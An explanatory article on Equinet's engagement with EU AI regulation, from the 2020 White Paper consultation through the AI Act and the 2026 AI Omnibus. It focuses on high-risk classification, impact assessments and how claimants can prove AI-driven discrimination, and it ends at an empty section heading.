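# Equinet's response to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

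## Equinet, the White Paper and the 2020 consultation

Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, is an association of public institutions that help victims of discrimination and promote equal treatment in their own countries. In 2020 it took part in a European Commission consultation on how the EU should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission had set out its thinking in a White Paper, a document in which it presents policy options before drafting a law. The process eventually led to the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. Equinet followed the legislation from the consultation to the final negotiations, and argued repeatedly about which AI systems need safeguards, how a person can prove that an AI system discriminated, and who should enforce equality law when that happens.

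### Equality bodies and their network

EU law requires every member state to have an equality body. According to *Together for Equality*, Equinet's review of its work in 2021, the Race Equality Directive of 2000 was the first law to require one. Directives on equal treatment of women and men added the same requirement for employment in 2002 and for goods and services in 2004. The Employment Equality Directive, also from 2000, covers age, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation at work, but it did not require an equality body, so national law determined whether one could act on those grounds.

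Equinet complained for years that the directives barely specified the powers, funding and guarantees of independence that equality bodies should have. Two further directives, adopted in 2024, set minimum standards and gave member states until 19 June 2026 to put them into national law. Equinet therefore represented bodies of very unequal strength throughout the AI Act negotiations.

Some equality bodies can go to court. In Belgium, Unia sued a Brussels public transport operator that had twice turned down a qualified applicant who wore a headscarf. According to Equinet, the court ruled that the operator had discriminated directly on religion and indirectly on gender, and the woman received more than 50,000 euros. Indirect discrimination means a neutral-looking rule or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman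 checks whether employers carry out legally required pay surveys. Its findings are not binding, but it can ask a separate board for an order backed by a financial penalty. When parents complained about school admission criteria, the Czech Public Defender of Rights could only issue recommendations, but the school inspectorate then built these into its inspections.

Equinet has a secretariat in Brussels and no enforcement powers. It trains its members' staff, circulates good practice, and represents equality bodies in EU lawmaking. In 2020 it had 49 members, including some in countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Serbia and the United Kingdom. Several countries have more than one member, and Croatia has three. The Commission pays for part of Equinet's work, so in 2020 Equinet was responding to one of its own funders. The Open Society Foundation also supported its training on AI.

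### The White Paper and the consultation

Before becoming Commission president in December 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. Within that time, on 19 February 2020, the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options but included no draft law. Wahl (2020), in *Commission: White Paper on AI*, summarised its two aims as promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks of certain uses. The Commission also wanted to act ahead of member states, because differing national AI rules could split the single market and weaken legal certainty. Most of the new obligations it was considering were for uses it classed as high-risk.

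The White Paper's first paragraph lists discrimination among the dangers of AI, along with others such as opaque decision-making and intrusion into private life. A passage about enforcement was more useful to Equinet. In it, the Commission conceded that many AI systems are opaque, complex and unpredictable, which makes it harder for authorities and affected people to check whether a decision complied with equality and fundamental rights rules. EU equality law already applied to decisions made with AI, as it did to those made by people, so the problem the Commission described was finding out what had happened and getting a remedy. Equinet built much of its case on this point.

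The consultation opened on the day of the White Paper and closed on 14 June 2020. The Commission used an online survey with three parts: measures to support the development and uptake of AI, options for a future regulatory framework, and safety and liability. No part was devoted to equality law, and Equinet's concerns fitted best in the second. In December 2020, Wahl reported that the Commission had counted more than 1,250 contributions from all over the world in its first summary report. Both citizens and organisations responded. Some respondents sent position papers, and the Commission later analysed the main arguments in these papers separately, by stakeholder group, in the impact assessment for the AI Act.

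No copy of Equinet's own submission turned up, so what follows relies on the report Equinet published in June 2020, its notice announcing that report, a position paper of 2021–22, and its statements from the negotiations of 2023. The Commission put the full consultation feedback online in July 2020, and the submission may well be there. *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, an overview page on Equinet's website, lists a contribution to the White Paper but does not give its date, form or requests. Equinet's news listing for that spring has an entry on 12 May for a submission to a different Commission consultation, on the rule of law, but nothing on the White Paper up to 10 June. Equinet may have sent its answer in the last four days of the consultation, or sent it earlier without announcing it.

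### The report of June 2020

*Regulating for an Equal AI* (Allen and Masters, 2020) is the fullest document from those months. Robin Allen QC and Dee Masters are barristers at Cloisters, a London chambers, where they run a consultancy on AI law. Equinet commissioned the study from them in the summer of 2019, well before the White Paper existed, because its board had noticed that nobody had written a European study of what AI meant for equality. The study was first planned as an internal training tool. The board suspected that many equality bodies had a limited grasp of how AI could discriminate and needed practical advice on applying existing law.

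Allen and Masters surveyed Equinet's members and met them in Paris, Brussels and Berlin between September and November 2019. They worked through four case studies under existing law: a simple automated decision, facial recognition, the prediction of risk, and a decision on immigration status. As the work went on, they widened their intended readership to include data protection authorities, consumer regulators and computer scientists, whose help equality bodies would need, as well as governments and European institutions.

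Allen and Masters were revising their report when the White Paper came out. They took account of it in a joint introduction dated May 2020, which Equinet's chair, Tena Šimonović Einwalter, also signed. The three welcomed the Commission's ambition and offered the report's conclusions as responses to "many of the key questions underlying the Commission's consultation". They also made a polite but fairly basic criticism, that the White Paper dealt primarily with the "supply side", meaning the developers, vendors and distributors of AI. They wanted equal attention for the people affected by AI and their ability to discover a violation and act on it.

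(They called these people "users" of AI, which can confuse a reader who comes to the report from the later documents. In Equinet's position paper a "user" is an organisation that operates an AI system, and so a possible defendant.)

They gave two reasons for the change of focus. The first was that legislators cannot know what new rules AI requires until somebody finds out where enforcement of the existing equality rules fails in practice, and those failures should determine what the new law contains. The second was that AI damages enforcement and redress more than any other part of human rights protection. They cited the White Paper's passage on opacity and went well beyond it, warning of "widespread denial of access to justice" as AI systems spread. The introduction gives no figures to support that forecast. The first argument holds even if AI rarely discriminates, since legislators would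 still have to know whether the existing rules work.

The report's 30 recommendations are less of an answer to the Commission than the introduction suggests. Seventeen are for equality bodies, which Allen and Masters urged to set up AI teams, hire data scientists, look for gaps in national law and bring test cases. Six are for national authorities, including a proposal for a public registry of the state's uses of AI. Only the last seven concern European institutions and Equinet. In these, Allen and Masters asked the EU to consult equality bodies on any AI legislation, ensure they have adequate powers and money, and keep international trade rules from blocking transparency. The recommendations do not amount to a design for a regulation, and the summary says that the report was "not a full response" to the consultation.

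A disclaimer also assigns the report's views to its authors. The safest reading is that the joint introduction represents Equinet's views, because Equinet's chair signed it, and that the recommendations are expert advice which Equinet paid for and promoted. On 10 June 2020, four days before the deadline for replies to the Commission, Equinet published a notice encouraging readers to use the report and two shorter companion documents in their own replies. The notice also summarised Equinet's position at the time, which was that equality should be a central consideration in any EU approach to AI, and that equality bodies should have adequate powers, secure resources and a place in the expert groups working on new legislation. Helena Dalli, the European Commissioner for Equality, had supported much the same thing in her preface to the report.

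Equinet later claimed in its 2021 work plan that the White Paper had referred to the report. But the White Paper came out almost four months before the report, so the Commission could at most have mentioned a study still in progress.

### The position paper and its "two submissions"

Equinet's next major text on the subject was *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, a position paper with eight recommendations for the future law. Milla Vidina of the Equinet secretariat wrote it with contributions from a group of members working on AI. It is a more authoritative statement of what the network wanted than the 2020 report, since the secretariat published it expressly to reflect the position of equality bodies, though it carries a disclaimer that individual members may not agree with it.

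The paper appears to be a 2021 text that Equinet released in 2022. Its copyright line is dated 2021, while Equinet's overview page places it in 2022. In the opening, Vidina describes the Commission's proposal as "forthcoming", but a page later she criticises the "current draft" and its Article 7. The Commission published that draft on 21 April 2021, so she probably began the paper before then and revised the recommendations afterwards without updating the opening. Equinet's undated notice of the "newly published" paper was written when the Parliament and the Council were already seeking agreement on the draft, which fits a release in 2022.

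Vidina's paper matters for the lost submission because she based it on the 2020 report and on two submissions that Equinet had made to the Commission's consultation on AI, "one targeted and one general". She did not identify them further, but the obvious candidates are the two earlier contributions to the Commission listed on Equinet's overview page, one on the White Paper in 2020 and one to a public consultation in 2021. However, Vidina wrote "consultation" in the singular, which could mean two replies to the same exercise, and Equinet's review of 2021 mentions submissions on the proposed regulation without saying how many. The evidence leans towards one submission in each year but does not establish which was the targeted one.

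This limits how much anyone can infer from the position paper about Equinet's 2020 response. Some of the paper's demands may repeat what Equinet told the Commission that year, but a complaint about an article of the 2021 draft cannot.

### From the White Paper to the AI Omnibus

The proposal of April 2021 drew fewer responses than the White Paper, with 304 pieces of feedback by the 6 August deadline, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Parliament and the Council then worked out their own amendments and met in 2023 for the trilogues, the negotiations in which the two institutions agree on a final text with the Commission's help. Equinet had set out broad principles in 2020, but its *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* (2023) lists specific articles and asks for each to be adopted or amended. Before the last round of trilogues that December, Equinet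 and ENNHRI, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, issued a joint statement on behalf of more than 60 national authorities.

The Commission proposed amending the AI Act, through a law known as the AI Omnibus, little more than a year after the Act came into force.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes the White Paper and opens the consultation |
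| 10 June 2020 | Equinet announces the report by Allen and Masters |
| 14 June 2020 | The consultation closes |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 2022 | Equinet releases its position paper, with a 2021 copyright date |
| 2023 | The Parliament and the Council negotiate the final text |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
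| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Omnibus |

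## Risk categories and safeguards against discrimination

The obligations the Commission was considering in 2020 would have been expensive to meet. Developers would have had to train their systems on representative data, keep records of that data and of their methods, explain a system's limits to buyers, allow for human oversight, and pass an assessment before selling a system. The Commission proposed to apply these obligations only to high-risk applications, so their reach would have depended heavily on how the law defined high risk.

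### The White Paper's two-part test

An application would be high-risk if it met both of two conditions. First, it had to belong to a sector where significant risks are generally likely, and the law would list every such sector. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security. Second, the particular use had to be likely to create significant risks. A hospital's appointment scheduling software would meet the first condition but not the second, since a fault in it would rarely do serious harm. The Commission suggested judging a use by its effects on people, for example whether it affected their legal rights or something of similar importance, or could cause injury or significant "material or immaterial damage".

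The White Paper would class some applications as high-risk in any sector: tools for recruitment and other decisions affecting workers' rights, remote biometric identification such as facial recognition in public places, and other intrusive surveillance. The Commission left room to add others and mentioned applications affecting consumer rights as a possibility. Applications not classed as high-risk would stay under existing law, with a voluntary quality label for companies.

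DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for digital technology companies, made the industry's case for this approach in its consultation response. Its main argument was that duties should be proportionate. The same AI product can be harmless in one setting and risky in another, so duties should depend on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on the human oversight around the system. DIGITALEUROPE argued that expensive, repeated assessments would hurt small companies most. It also asked the Commission to consider the downsides of not using AI, since the person doing the job instead may be biased too. Finally, it wanted legal certainty, so that companies could tell in advance whether their products were high-risk.

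For the sake of certainty, DIGITALEUROPE opposed an open-ended set of exceptions and asked the Commission to drop "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk, because the term could cover anything from lost data to emotional distress. That request matters a great deal for discrimination. Someone whom a system rejects because of their ethnic origin may have lost little that a court can easily price, and much of the injury lies in the unequal treatment itself. (DIGITALEUROPE did not ignore discrimination. It discussed a system that harms one racial group because of unrepresentative training data, and suggested that the law could set minimum accuracy levels for different groups.)

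The association called the two-part test broadly workable but wanted the use to count for more than the sector. It wanted developers and the organisations operating AI systems to assess each use so that duties could fit the actual risk. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also recommended revising the high-risk definition that July, according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*.

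### Equinet's alternative

In the 2020 report, Allen and Masters briefly questioned whether the law should treat AI as one more regulated product. They found useful parallels with products such as medical devices but thought the comparison had limits. Equinet developed this criticism much further in its 2021–22 position paper, the earliest available text in which it set out a detailed alternative to the Commission's approach.

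Product safety law mainly covers products that injure people when they malfunction, but an AI system can discriminate while working as its developer intended. Equinet therefore asked the EU to define harm in terms of equality and other fundamental rights, and to include immaterial harm and harm to groups and society. It wanted stricter safeguards against these harms than against ordinary product risks.

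The White Paper's test already covered fundamental rights and immaterial damage, so Equinet's main addition was the collective element. A recruitment tool that takes a few points off every applicant from one district may barely change any one person's chances, yet over thousands of applications it can keep a minority out of a company. Equinet overstated its complaint about the 2021 draft when it claimed that the draft classified systems as high-risk exclusively on the basis of product safety law. The draft also had a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, and Equinet defended that list two years later.

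Equinet's most radical proposal was to reverse the Commission's plan to sort AI systems into risk categories and then examine the high-risk ones. It wanted an equality and human rights impact assessment before a system was assigned a risk level, which could determine the amount of oversight and the size of sanctions and compensation. Third parties would take part so that the process did not rely only on self-assessment by developers and users, and the people affected would help design and carry out the assessment. Assessors would repeat it throughout the system's life. The White Paper gave grounds for this repetition, acknowledging that some discrimination comes from correlations a system finds in its data, which nobody could have anticipated at the design stage.

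Others besides Equinet wanted impact assessments. Allen and Masters had noted that interest in them was growing in the UK and that Canada had adopted them. On the day the consultation closed, Homo Digitalis (2020), an Athens-based group, noted that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, wanted mandatory human rights impact assessments.

Equinet's recommendations were inconsistent about which systems need an assessment. Recommendation IV made assessments mandatory only for systems whose uses "show evident discrimination risks", which exempts a spelling checker but assumes that somebody has already judged its risk. Recommendation VI required an assessment before a system could be assigned any risk level. An obvious objection is that this defeats the purpose of sorting by risk, since even the developer of a spelling checker would have to pay for an assessment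 before the program could be classed as low-risk.

Equinet also argued, incorrectly, that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires an impact assessment for all machine learning systems. The provision it cited, Article 35(3)(a), covers extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions about them, so it does not cover a system that detects cracks in railway tracks.

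The GDPR provision suggests a workable version of the idea. A developer could answer a few short questions, such as whether the system ranks, selects or prices people, and carry out a full assessment only if the answer was yes. That would be a small burden for the developer of a spelling checker. However, developers would still be answering the questions themselves, and they would have an obvious interest in answering no. DIGITALEUROPE wanted risk assessments too, so its disagreement with Equinet was mostly about who should make them and which harms should count.

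### Equality duties

Equinet wanted equality duties to complement the assessments. Discrimination law mostly forbids people to do something. An equality duty obliges an organisation to promote equality and prevent discrimination before anybody has complained. Equinet's earlier research had found three kinds in European countries:

- **Preventive duties** require public and private organisations to take measures against discrimination and harassment, either in employment or in providing goods and services.
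- **Institutional duties** require public and private organisations to promote equality for their employees or for the people who use their services.
- **Mainstreaming duties** oblige public authorities to take equality into account in all their work, including when they draft laws, set budgets, regulate and make policy.

Equinet wanted preventive and institutional duties for all AI developers and users, and mainstreaming duties at least for those in the public sector. They would have to recruit and promote a diverse workforce and monitor how their systems affected equality, or face sanctions.

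A British case illustrates what a mainstreaming duty can achieve. In 2017 South Wales Police considered whether its facial recognition could discriminate directly but, according to Allen and Masters, apparently did not consider indirect discrimination. Ed Bridges argued in court that the force had breached the UK's Public Sector Equality Duty. The High Court rejected this argument because there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated. Allen and Masters objected that the evidence was missing because the system was not transparent. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on this point and held that the police should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, so Bridges did not have to prove that it was.

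### A tool that screens tenants

Suppose a company sells private landlords a tool that reads applicants' payslips, bank statements and rental histories, and scores how likely each applicant is to pay the rent.

The tool would probably not have been high-risk under the White Paper's test. The Commission would have considered an application's use only if it belonged to a listed sector, and private housing was not among the sectors it mentioned. The tool's use would otherwise have counted as high-risk, since being refused a home is surely as serious as many decisions about legal rights. The sectors mentioned were only examples, and the Commission could have added housing to the list or created an exception for consumers. Without either change, the company would have had no new duties, although EU law would still have forbidden landlords to turn people away because of their ethnic origin.

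Equinet's approach would have required one assessment before the company sold the tool and another once landlords were using it. Assessors, including tenants, would have compared the scores of different groups and looked for the causes of any gap. Recent immigrants have short rental histories in the country and may score badly whatever their income, which could amount to indirect discrimination. If most landlords in a city bought the same tool, the assessors would also have had to consider segregation, which cannot be detected from a single refusal. The tool would very likely have received a high risk rating.

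Equinet proposed duties for all users, with no exemption for small ones. This would have been awkward for a landlord with a single flat, who would have had to monitor the tool's effects on equality using evidence from perhaps three tenancies in a decade.

Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, has no entry for private housing. It does cover credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, among other areas, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A recital to the Act gives housing as an example of a service that a credit score can determine access to. The Act therefore probably treats a tool that predicts whether someone will pay the rent as high-risk, but not one that uses social media accounts to predict which tenants will be noisy, though the second seems at least as likely to discriminate.

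### Articles 6 and 27 of the AI Act

By 2023 Equinet was basing its arguments on the Commission's risk categories. The Parliament and the Council were considering an exemption for systems that were on the Annex III list but posed little risk in practice. Equinet and ENNHRI asked both institutions to return to the Commission's original approach, in which every listed use was automatically high-risk. They argued that the exemption would let developers with no expertise in fundamental rights decide which systems were dangerous, and give them a reason to play down the risks. In support, they cited an opinion from the Parliament's legal service.

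In the position paper, Equinet had refused to accept any risk level without an assessment, but now it was defending a list that applied without one. It still distrusted developers who assess themselves, and the list was the safer of the options available in December 2023. But the exemption has a reasonable purpose. Software that files job applications by date is a recruitment tool of a sort, so without an exemption it could face the same duties as software that ranks the applicants.

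The exemption became Article 6(3). Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is part of certain products that need an outside safety assessment, or if Annex III lists its use. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, so the company with the tenant tool could not rely on it. Developers decide whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasons (Article 6(4)) and register the system in an EU database (Article 49(2)).

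Equinet had more success with impact assessments. In its 2023 recommendations, it supported the Parliament's proposal to make organisations that use high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights, with input from equality bodies. It reasoned that discrimination law applies to how people use a system, so someone has to examine that use. Equinet and ENNHRI later compared AI with products that had injured people even though their makers had identified the safety risks during development. They wanted the duty to assess these effects to cover private companies as well as public bodies, because both are major sources of discrimination. They also warned against covering companies only through a planned directive on corporate due diligence, which would have required companies to collect less information.

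The result, Article 27, is narrower. Public bodies and private organisations providing public services must make an assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. So must anyone who uses a listed system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe the intended use, the people it is likely to affect, the specific risks, the human oversight, and what the user will do if something goes wrong. A private employer with recruitment software has no such duty, even though recruitment was one of the Commission's exceptions in 2020. A professional landlord with the rent-scoring tool probably has this duty because of the entry on credit. The Act encourages consultation with affected groups in a recital but does not require it.

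### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2), so that exempted systems would no longer appear in the database, and postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Equinet and ENNHRI opposed both changes in a statement of 12 March 2026. The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2026), forwarded the statement to the Dutch Senate the next day.

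The two networks argued that without public registration, affected people and the authorities protecting their rights would find it almost impossible to check whether developers were using the exemption lawfully. Registration also helps to establish who must carry out an impact assessment under Article 27. The networks doubted that removing the requirement would save much money, since the paperwork was fairly light, and pointed out that the EU already has stricter registration rules for medical devices.

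The Commission justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The networks replied that the legal duties did not depend on voluntary standards, and that the Commission could have issued its own specifications. They argued that slow preparations might hold up enforcement but were no reason to postpone the safeguards. They asked for the original date if possible and a minimal delay if not. They also wanted any relief for smaller companies to depend on the system's risk, not the developer's size.

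They were partly successful on registration. Developers must still register exempted systems, but according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) they no longer have to publish the member states where they sell a system or their reasons for considering it exempt. An equality body can therefore see in the database that a developer has claimed an exemption, but needs other information to judge whether the claim is plausible.

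They lost on the deadlines. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The duties now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. These match the latest dates in the Commission's proposal.

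EDRi also criticised the move of AI systems in machinery from the Act's general high-risk regime to machinery law. It argued that machinery law was not designed to deal with bias or the surveillance of workers, an objection similar to Equinet's earlier complaint about product safety. Article 27 still requires impact assessments, and organisations may now reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments.

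Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considered the demands on high-risk systems excessive, but also found the changes mostly cosmetic because they gave developers more time without solving the underlying problem. EDRi warned that systems already on the market before the new deadline may avoid the full high-risk duties unless their developers substantially modify them. For example, the company with the tenant tool may never have to meet those duties if it starts selling the tool in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged.

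## Proving discrimination by an AI system

EU equality law applies to AI systems in every risk category, and the main rule that helps people prove discrimination predates the White Paper by twenty years.

### How the burden of proof shifts

The rule is in Article 8 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), the Race Equality Directive. The later directives on employment and on sex equality use identical wording, as Ringelheim (2019) notes. A case has two steps:

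1. The claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination. Lawyers call this a prima facie case.
2. The defendant must then prove that there was no discrimination. If the court remains undecided, the defendant loses.

At the first step, a claimant needs more than a suspicion but does not have to prove that the defendant discriminated or intended to. National rules may allow statistics as evidence. The shift in the burden of proof does not apply in criminal cases. Member states may also exclude it from proceedings in which the court itself investigates the facts, and they may adopt rules that favour claimants more.

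An opaque AI system can stop a claimant at the first step, because a rejected applicant may have nothing to tell a court. Unlike an applicant whom an interviewer insults, one whom software ranks 700th gets the same polite email as everybody else and may not know that software was involved.

The Court of Justice of the EU faced a similar problem in 1989, in a case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. The company paid supplements to basic wages under criteria that only it knew, and women earned less on average than men, according to the summary in ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991). The Court held that if a pay system is totally opaque and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. She did not have to identify the criterion responsible,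 but she still needed the averages, and a rejected job applicant seldom has comparable figures.

Two later judgments concern people who tried to get such information. University College Dublin refused Patrick Kelly a place on a master's course. He believed he was better qualified than a woman who got one, and asked to see the other candidates' applications. In 2011 the Court held that the burden of proof rules did not entitle him to see them, but that national courts had to make sure a refusal to disclose did not defeat the purpose of the rules. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same software job in Germany and was never interviewed, though the employer did not dispute that her qualifications matched the advertisement. In 2012 the Court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired somebody else, but that a court could count the company's refusal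 to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

Silence can therefore help a claimant only alongside other evidence, and she has to start a case before she knows whether a court will find the evidence sufficient.

### A hiring example

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 2,000 applications for similar jobs. The software shortlists 400 of the 1,000 men and 240 of the 1,000 women, so the selection rates are 40% for men and 24% for women. The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. At the men's rate, the software would have shortlisted another 160 women.

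A rejected woman has only her own result, while the employer has the applications and the shortlist, and the software company may have the scores. Data protection law lets her ask for the data held about her, but not for the other 1,999 applications.

If she somehow obtained the totals, they would very probably be enough to shift the burden. Chance alone would produce such a large gap far less than once in a billion times if the software were equally likely to shortlist men and women. (The numbers matter as well as the ratio. If the software had shortlisted four of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.5, but chance could easily explain it.)

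EU law sets no fixed ratio for deciding whether a disparity is large enough to suggest discrimination, whereas American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide that Equinet commissioned for equality bodies, Mittelstadt (2024) found that European courts use phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" and decide case by case. He recommends comparing both the proportions of each group that meet a requirement and the proportions that do not, as the Court of Justice did in *Seymour-Smith* (1999). In that case 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89, and the Court doubted that the difference was large enough. The gap in the hiring example is much wider, but it looks smaller if one compares rejections, since the software rejects 76% of women and 60% of men, a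 ratio of 1.27.

The totals would not establish whether the software used applicants' sex, whether any particular woman deserved an interview, or whether the employer had a good reason for the difference. Those questions belong mostly to the second step.

In that case, the employer could try to show that the software did not cause the gap, for instance because fewer women had a licence that the job legally requires. Otherwise it would have to justify the practice by proving that the software serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Suppose the software marks applicants down for career breaks because these were associated with poor performance in its training data. The employer would need evidence that breaks predict poor performance in these jobs, and that no less discriminatory method would work about as well. If the software used sex itself as a reason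 for rejection, that would be direct discrimination, which an employer can defend only under narrow exceptions.

Once the burden of proof shifts to the employer, an employer that cannot find out why its software favours men will struggle to prove that favouring them is necessary. The existing rule is therefore quite demanding for users of opaque AI, but only if claimants can first establish a presumption of discrimination.

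### The case studies in the 2020 report

Allen and Masters relied on this rule in their report. The first of their four case studies needed no statistics. A British gym chain used members' titles to decide which changing room their cards would open, and its computer treated "Doctor" as male, so a woman with a medical degree could not get into the women's changing room. This was direct sex discrimination, and the company admitted its mistake without a court case. She could prove it because she knew she had been shut out and the computer's rule was simple enough for somebody to find.

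Facial recognition was a harder case. Allen and Masters cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which commercial systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They argued that such errors could establish indirect discrimination, and that a defendant would struggle to justify them when better training data could reduce the bias. Allen and Masters misdescribed the research here, because Buolamwini and Gebru used their more balanced set of faces to test the systems, not to retrain them. The argument for indirect discrimination does not depend on that study, however. In American government tests in 2019, the gaps differed in size between products, so a buyer could often have chosen a less discriminatory one.

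The third case concerned software that British local authorities used to decide which benefit claims to check most closely for fraud. In one audit, the software rated 33% of claimants as high-risk, against an expected 20%, and all ten people in a random sample of the high-risk group were working women. Allen and Masters acknowledged that this could be a coincidence, but they expected people to challenge such systems under *Danfoss* and suggested that courts might treat a lack of transparency as enough by itself to shift the burden of proof. That goes further than *Danfoss*, which also involved a pay gap among a fairly large group. Ten cases are a reason to ask for the full figures, especially as the proportion of working women among all claimants cannot be determined from the sample.

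The last case Allen and Masters discuss is the most encouraging for claimants, because a published list of data sources was enough to build the argument without seeing inside the system. To check whether EU citizens had lived in the country for five years, the British government searched tax records and thirteen kinds of benefit data, but not child benefit or child tax credits. Women made up 87% of child benefit recipients, so the omission could make it harder for women to prove their residence. Allen and Masters saw no good reason for it, though they conceded that there might be a technical one. Their argument lacked evidence of how many women had actually failed the check.

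Allen and Masters also looked to data protection law for a way to see inside the "black box". Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. European data protection authorities took this to mean an explanation of the reasons, but not necessarily disclosure of the full algorithm. Allen and Masters thought the Court of Justice might one day interpret the law more generously, but advised against waiting for that. They urged Equinet and its members to raise the matter in their replies to the White Paper, though it is unknown whether Equinet did.

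The Court partly answered this question in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Such an explanation helps a claimant understand her own result, but it does not give her other people's results.

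### Equinet's later demands

In the first recommendation of its 2021–22 position paper, Equinet asked for the AI Act to refer explicitly to equality, partly because AI can disadvantage groups that no existing ground of discrimination covers. In the second, on remedies, it complained that the Commission's draft had no complaints procedure for the people affected and no provision for redress. Equinet wanted individual and collective remedies for harm from any AI system, whatever its risk class, and a right to an understandable explanation of decisions involving AI. It also wanted equality bodies and public interest organisations to be able to file complaints that the authorities would have to investigate.

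Neither recommendation mentions the burden of proof. Equinet addressed the issue in 2023, when it asked negotiators to adopt two of the Parliament's amendments, one to Article 52 and one adding Article 68c, so that people affected by AI would have the information they need to shift the burden. Equinet listed the "reversal of the burden of proof" among the remedies that equality law already provides, so it was asking for the means to use an existing rule.

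A new presumption of discrimination would be a stronger measure. The EU created one for pay in the 2023 Pay Transparency Directive. An employer that has not met its transparency duties must generally prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has not established a prima facie case. A similar law for AI could presume discrimination whenever an employer failed to keep or disclose its shortlisting figures. Allen and Masters came closest to this idea with their reading of *Danfoss*, but they were predicting what courts might do under existing law. They did not propose such a presumption in any of their 30 recommendations, and Equinet did not propose one in the position paper's recommendations on redress or in its 2023 demands.

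Even the more modest demand is open to the objection that disclosure would expose trade secrets. A software company may have spent years on its model, and competitors could copy it if every rejected applicant were allowed to inspect it. Applicants could also learn to game the model. Allen and Masters, who wanted to keep trade rules from blocking transparency, still accepted that some protection of trade secrets was justified.

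One response to claims of secrecy is to let a regulator or court see the sensitive material in confidence. The Parliament proposed a recital, which Equinet kept in its suggested wording, that would have allowed supervisory authorities to examine training data and models, and in exceptional cases source code, once they had exhausted other means. The authorities would have had to respect trade secrets and delete the material when the investigation ended. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the Austrian case, holding that a company that claims secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

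The objection is also much weaker when applied to the information a claimant needs first. A competitor could learn nothing about how the software works from the figures 400 and 240, and nobody could identify an applicant from them.

### What claimants got

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about them. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The Parliament's version also covered the related input data. That would have helped people in the same position as the women whose child benefit records the British government did not search.

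In the hiring example, a rejected woman could learn from this explanation that the software had marked her down for a career break. She could then use public statistics to show that women take more such breaks, and might establish a prima facie case without the employer's totals. If she were told only that her "overall profile" had scored poorly, the explanation would help her little. Article 86 does not entitle her to the selection rates of men and women, and it covers only high-risk systems, although Equinet had wanted wider coverage. Because it depends on the high-risk category, its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

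Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the AI Act can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether products comply with EU rules. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not require it to investigate every complaint, and Article 85 provides no compensation. The Parliament proposed a separate right to challenge the authority's decisions in court, which Equinet supported, but the final Act omits it, so complainants must rely on national law to bring such a challenge.

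In September 2022, the Commission had proposed a stronger measure, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems once a claimant had made a plausible case for damages. If a company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. These presumptions would have covered fault and causation rather than discrimination, but the power to order disclosure would have addressed the problem that Kelly and Meister faced.

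In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software and has its own disclosure rules, but its preamble rules out liability for discrimination alone. Rejected applicants therefore have only Article 8 and its equivalents, plus whatever they can learn through Article 86 and the GDPR.

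### The limits of statistics

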